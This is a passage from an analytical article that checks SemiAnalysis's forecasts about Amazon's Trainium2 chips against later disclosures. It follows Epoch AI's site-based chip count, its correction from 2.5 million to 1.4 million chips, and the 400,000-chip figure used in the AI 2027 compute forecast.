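SemiAnalysis was also right that Trainium2 had no major outside customer besides Anthropic. In September 2025, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues still described Anthropic as the only large one, with needs well above Amazon's own. Other big customers came later, mostly for later chips. OpenAI agreed to use about 2 GW of Trainium capacity, but only from 2027, according to Amazon's April results. In July, Amazon named Uber, Pinterest and several start-ups, including poolside, which it had already named as a customer in December 2024 and now listed among companies that had made "commitments". Databricks, which SemiAnalysis had expected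 to be the second-largest outside customer, was not on the list, although Amazon gave the names only as examples.

The forecast about AWS's growth came true quickly. Amazon reported that AWS sales rose 24% in the last quarter of 2025, to $35.6 billion from about $28.7 billion a year earlier. Trainium and Graviton together were bringing in over $10 billion a year, or about $2.5 billion a quarter, and had at least doubled in a year. Their quarterly sales had therefore risen by about $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion, or roughly 4 to 9 of the 24 percentage points. Without that increase, AWS would have grown by 15% to 20%. SemiAnalysis was probably also right about part of the cause, but Amazon didn't separate Trainium from Graviton, and a chip count can't be confirmed from sales figures without the rent per chip. Patel and colleagues predicted in December 2025 that growth would keep accelerating,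 and it reached 39% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Amazon (2026).

The prediction that Anthropic would struggle to keep up with its competitors looks wrong, at least commercially. Anthropic's annualized revenue grew from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to more than $30 billion by April 2026. But Anthropic did not depend on Trainium2 alone. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues believed that Google's chips were handling most of its inference in 2025, and Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, lists Trainium as one of four chip families the company uses. The article's concern about Trainium2 may therefore still have been justified.

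On 4 December 2026, SemiAnalysis returned to its 2024 forecasts in *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon*. Xie, Ahmad and Chu (2026) recalled that the Trainium2 article had put Amazon "on a path to eventually providing a competitive custom silicon" for training and inference, and concluded that Amazon "has finally proven itself". Their evidence is that Trainium3 delivers more performance per dollar than Nvidia's GB300 on InferenceX, SemiAnalysis's own benchmark for running models. This supports the inference half of the forecast well, but it concerns Trainium2's successor, and an inference benchmark can't show how well Trainium trains a model across hundreds of thousands of chips. The sentence they quoted was also one of the article's more optimistic ones, and the word "eventually" made its forecast hard to get wrong.

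Xie and colleagues also reported that Amazon would start selling Trainium3 to outside buyers in 2027. If Amazon publishes the revenue from those sales, outsiders will be able to use it to estimate at least that part of its chip production, as they do for Nvidia.

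## 2026: how the figures were used to count the world's AI computing power

Only paying customers can see SemiAnalysis's full Trainium2 volume figures, so public counts of AI chips have to rely on the figures in its articles. The main example of such a count is Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a free database that estimates how many AI chips the largest designers have delivered each quarter. It covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and two Chinese companies, Huawei and Cambricon. Their chips totaled about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025.

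Epoch AI was least confident in its Amazon figures. Amazon and Google both keep most of their AI chips for their own data centers, but Google buys its chips through Broadcom, which reports its AI chip revenue every quarter. Epoch AI can estimate Google's share of that revenue and divide it by a price per chip. Amazon has its own design unit, and the outside firms that help it, Marvell and Alchip, earn much less from Trainium than Broadcom does from Google's chips.

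### Counting chips from the buildings

Epoch AI therefore started with the data centers. It tracks large sites through satellite images, permits and company statements, and two of them seemed to belong to Project Rainier: the New Carlisle campus and another in Madison, Mississippi. It estimated how many Trainium2 chips the two sites had at the end of 2025 and scaled the number up to cover everyone else's:

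all Trainium2 = chips at the two sites ÷ (the sites' share of Anthropic's Trainium2 × Anthropic's share of all Trainium2).

| Input | Central value | Range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips at New Carlisle | 714,000 | 500,000 to 1 million | Satellite images, Amazon's statements |
| Chips at Madison | 320,000 | 190,000 to 540,000 | Satellite images |
| The two sites' share of Anthropic's Trainium2 | 77.5% (midpoint) | 70% to 85% | SemiAnalysis |
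| Anthropic's share of all Trainium2 | 75% (midpoint) | 60% to 90% | A rough guess, partly from SemiAnalysis |

With the central values, the calculation is

1,034,000 ÷ (0.775 × 0.75) ≈ 1.78 million.

Epoch AI published a slightly higher result, 1.9 million, with a 90% range of 1.3 to 2.7 million. Its model draws values at random from each range instead of using midpoints, and it divides by Anthropic's share, so a lower share raises the total more than an equally higher share reduces it. Using 60% instead of 75% raises the total by 25%, while using 90% reduces it by only 17%.

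SemiAnalysis's work affects both shares. SemiAnalysis estimated that Anthropic's Trainium capacity in the first quarter of 2025, mostly before the two sites opened, was about 15% of what Anthropic would have in the fourth quarter. That leaves at most about 85% for the two sites. Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's share of all Trainium2 partly from the work of Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, who ranked Anthropic's needs above Amazon's own.

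The other evidence for Anthropic's share came from Amazon, which said its Trainium2 revenue grew 150% from the second quarter of 2025 to the third, as Project Rainier was starting up. Third-quarter revenue was therefore 2.5 times second-quarter revenue, so 60% of it was new. If all the new revenue came from Project Rainier, and Anthropic paid about the same rent per chip as other customers, Rainier had about 60% of the Trainium2 chips that AWS was renting out. This is reasonable evidence for the low end of the range, but nothing so specific supports the high end.

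The calculation does not use the estimate of 400,000 chips. By 2026, Epoch AI had its own figures for the sites, although its figure for the power of each building at New Carlisle may have come from SemiAnalysis.

### From 2.5 million to 1.4 million

Epoch AI's first total from this kind of evidence, published in early January 2026, was even higher, at 2.5 million chips. The inputs in the table can barely produce that number, since the 1,034,000 chips at the two sites imply a total of 2.46 million even with both shares at the bottom of their ranges. Epoch AI must have used higher site counts or lower shares in January, or combined them differently.

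On 5 February, Amazon said that 1.4 million Trainium2 chips had "landed". On 23 March, Epoch AI corrected its total from about 2.5 million to about 1.4 million, according to its *Changelog* (2026). It now takes the total from Amazon, but kept the Rainier calculation on its methodology page as supporting evidence.

Epoch AI wanted the number of chips delivered by the end of 2025. Amazon's figure of 1.4 million chips "landed" was apparently for a date five weeks later, which would make it slightly too high, but it would be too low if "landed" meant in operation. Epoch AI kept 1.4 million as its central estimate and suggested a margin of about 10%, or roughly 1.26 to 1.54 million.

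The correction removed 1.1 million chips, or about 720,000 H100-equivalents. That is 3% to 4% of the world total, so anyone using the database to follow the growth of AI computing worldwide would hardly have noticed. But the error was very large for Amazon's own chips. The January figure was about 1.8 times too high, and the difference was about 1.5 times the computing power that Epoch AI attributes to the whole New Carlisle campus at the end of 2025.

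Epoch AI also uses the chip counts to estimate how much of the world's chipmaking supplies the four largest designers, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, consumed in 2025. It found that they took over 90% of the high-bandwidth memory by value. Each Trainium2 has 96 gigabytes of this memory, at roughly $10 to $20 per gigabyte. If Epoch AI had assigned four-fifths of the 1.1 million extra chips to 2025, they would have added $0.8 billion to $1.7 billion of memory, or about 3% to 5% of a market that it puts at $31.6 billion. That would be a large error in a result that leaves less than 10% of the market for all other buyers.

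### Where the error may lie

If there were 1.4 million Trainium2 chips in total, the two sites had 74% of them by Epoch AI's count. The two shares in the formula would then have to multiply to 74%. They could be 85% and 87%, for example, but both values are near the top of their ranges. If both shares were at their midpoints, the sites had about 814,000 chips, a fifth fewer than Epoch AI estimated. An error of that size would not be surprising, because Epoch AI says its site estimates can easily be wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction.

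The dates make the site counts look less plausible. Epoch AI publishes them in H100-equivalents, and converting them back into Trainium2 chips gives:

| Date | New Carlisle | Madison | Both sites | All Trainium2 delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 June 2025 | 457,000 | 320,000 | 777,000 | About 750,000 |
| 23 December 2025 | 716,000 | 320,000 | 1.04 million | About 1.4 million |
| 23 March 2026 | 1.05 million | 320,000 | 1.37 million | At least 1.4 million |

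The last column comes from Epoch AI's own delivery estimates for 2025 and from Amazon's disclosure. In its methodology, Epoch AI gives about 750,000 chips for the two sites in mid-2025, the same as its estimate of all Trainium2 chips delivered by then. The two numbers can't both be right, because Amazon had been renting Trainium2 to other customers since December 2024 and Anthropic was using some elsewhere before the two sites opened. Some chips must also have been in transit or waiting for installation.

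Installation delays are a problem for the December figures too. Epoch AI's later *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes that chips typically start running about a quarter after they are sold. If "landed" meant delivered and Amazon needed that long to get the chips running, only the approximately 1.05 million that had arrived by the end of September would have been running at the end of December, and practically all of those would have been at the two sites.

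Epoch AI does not explain the gap, so any explanation is an inference. The simplest is that Amazon's assembly problems left some finished buildings partly empty, which satellite images would not show. This would explain the mid-2025 figures well, but it is less convincing for December, after Amazon had declared Project Rainier fully operational.

Epoch AI may also have credited New Carlisle with chips at other sites. Its notes on New Carlisle cite Amazon's figures of "nearly" 500,000 chips by October and a million planned by the end of the year. But Amazon's first figure covered several data centers, and its second covered every chip running Claude. Epoch AI points out that Amazon often uses the name Project Rainier for New Carlisle alone, so its reading is defensible. If the first figure included Madison, though, Epoch AI counted the Madison chips twice, and its October total of about 777,000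 for the two sites was more than 50% too high.

Madison is also uncertain because Amazon has confirmed that New Carlisle uses Trainium2, but not that Madison does. Epoch AI wrote in September 2026 that at least one industry analyst had described Madison as a Trainium site for Anthropic, and that it was likely but "less obvious" that Anthropic was the only user. The total is 1.78 million with Madison included and 1.23 million if it is left out, whether because of double counting or because it has other chips. Amazon's figure of 1.4 million lies between the two.

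An error in the power per chip is a less likely cause. Epoch AI assumes each Trainium2 needs 871 watts of IT power, which is already more than the 750 watts implied by SemiAnalysis's rack figures. The sites' total power would correspond to 814,000 chips only if each chip used about 1,100 watts.

The documentation of September 2026 also conflicts with the site counts. It uses a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of data center capacity at the end of 2025. At 871 watts each, all 1.4 million Trainium2 chips would need about 1.2 gigawatts. If half of Anthropic's capacity was Trainium2, Anthropic had about 58% of those chips, or roughly 800,000. But Epoch AI's site counts put 74% of all Trainium2 chips at two sites that it thinks are used mainly or entirely by Anthropic. The comparison doesn't show which figure is wrong, because the memo gives OpenAI's estimate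 of a competitor's capacity and the half is an assumption. Epoch AI's evidence therefore allows for anything from about 800,000 to over a million chips for Anthropic at the end of 2025.

The uncertainty matters much less for Anthropic's total computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had the equivalent of 1.19 million H100s at the end of 2025, with a range of 842,000 to 1.72 million. Raising Trainium2's share of the electrical power from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate by only 15%, because Trainium2 delivers about three-quarters as much computing per watt as the rest of Anthropic's chips.

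The site counts also provide the only public test of SemiAnalysis's original claim about Indiana. Epoch AI put New Carlisle at zero on 10 May 2025 and at the equivalent of 457,000 Trainium2 chips six weeks later. The 400,000 that Patel and colleagues gave in December 2024 was only about 12% below Epoch AI's figure for this first phase. By March 2026 the campus had the computing power of 1.05 million Trainium2 chips, close to the "just under a million" that SemiAnalysis had predicted. But the buildings that opened in 2026 may contain some Trainium3 chips, which are faster, so the campus may have had fewer chips than that. If Epoch AI's counts for this campus are too high, both comparisons make SemiAnalysis's figures look more accurate than they were.

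### What SemiAnalysis still supplies

Amazon's disclosure gave Epoch AI a total but not the dates when the chips arrived. For those, it still uses SemiAnalysis. The article of September 2025 included a chart of Trainium production by quarter, and Epoch AI measured the bars in the image. They showed about four times as much Trainium2 production in 2025 as in 2024, so 2024 accounted for about a fifth of the total. The first half of 2025 made up 40% to 45% of that year's production. Epoch AI smoothed this into steady growth of 11% to 22% per quarter and arrived at the following deliveries:

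- 2024: about 300,000
- First half of 2025: about 450,000
- Second half of 2025: about 650,000

Racks lagged behind chips, so deliveries were probably somewhat later than this. That makes 750,000 chips at two sites in mid-2025 even harder to believe.

According to Epoch AI, the bank Morgan Stanley forecast in February 2025 that the manufacturer TSMC would produce 1.1 million Trainium2 chips that year, plus about 180,000 Trainium3. The split in Epoch AI's timeline, 450,000 and 650,000, adds up to the same Trainium2 total. The match is partly luck, since the forecast was made early in the year and covers a stage of production some weeks before delivery.

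Still, the forecast could have helped in January 2026. If 2025 production was 1.1 million chips and four times that of 2024, then 2024 production was 275,000 and the total was 1.375 million. Both figures were available before Epoch AI published its estimate of 2.5 million, and their total is almost exactly the number Amazon disclosed a month later. But the forecast was almost a year old by then, and SemiAnalysis had since reported a surge in Trainium2 shipments, so it would have been reasonable to think the forecast too low.

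Older Amazon chips are harder to count. In SemiAnalysis's chart, 2024 production of Trainium1 and Inferentia is about 14% of all Trainium2 production in 2024 and 2025, or about 200,000 chips. The research firm Omdia estimated that Amazon deployed 1.3 million Trainium and Inferentia chips in 2024. Subtracting 300,000 Trainium2 chips leaves a million older ones, five times the number from SemiAnalysis's chart. Epoch AI does not know how Omdia divided its total between the chips, and gives a range of 200,000 to 1 million. The older chips have only about 30% of a Trainium2's rated speed, so the gap between the two estimates is about 160,000 H100-equivalents, less than a quarter of the Trainium2 correction.

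The price also comes from SemiAnalysis, which estimates that a Trainium2 costs Amazon about $4,000, while Nvidia's customers pay over $20,000 for an H100. Enough Trainium2 chips to match an H100's rated speed would cost Amazon about $6,000. Epoch AI finds this plausible because Amazon does most of the design itself and pays its partners little, and because Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's more complex B200 costs only about $6,000 to produce. At $4,000 each, 1.4 million chips cost $5.6 billion and 2.5 million cost $10 billion. Few other estimates of the price exist, so an error in SemiAnalysis's figure would carry over into Epoch AI's estimate of Amazon's spending.

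### The 400,000 in a forecast of AI progress

The original estimate more clearly influenced *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress published in April 2025. Its supplement on computing power, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), estimated that Anthropic had about 360,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, "a lot of this being recently added by a 400k Trainium2 cluster". The 400,000 figure almost certainly came from SemiAnalysis.

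SemiAnalysis had described a cluster still being deployed, but Dean treated much of it as already available. If Dean counted the full cluster, it made up about 270,000 of the 360,000 H100-equivalents. The cluster could not have been complete by then. According to Epoch AI's timeline, Amazon received only about 300,000 Trainium2 chips for all purposes in 2024, and Epoch AI's site data show no computing power at New Carlisle until after 10 May 2025.

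Anthropic's spending gives a separate check. Epoch AI used reported cloud computing costs of $2.5 billion in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025 to estimate that Anthropic was spending at a rate of about $3.58 billion a year at the end of 2024. It assumed a price of $1.95 per hour for each H100-equivalent. With 8,760 hours in a year, this gives

$3.58 billion ÷ ($1.95 × 8,760) ≈ 209,000 H100-equivalents,

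with a range of 145,000 to 298,000. Dean's figure is 72% higher than the central estimate and above the top of the range. Since the calculation uses no chip counts, an error in the Trainium2 figures can't have caused the difference.

The mistake probably did little harm to the scenario, because Dean modeled the leading AI company on OpenAI, not Anthropic. But it made Anthropic look closer to OpenAI, which Dean put at 460,000 H100s. With Epoch AI's figure, Anthropic would have had less than half of that total instead of more than three-quarters. The supplement still gave the 360,000 figure in December 2025. By then Amazon had announced that Project Rainier was in use, ten months after the date for which Dean had counted it.
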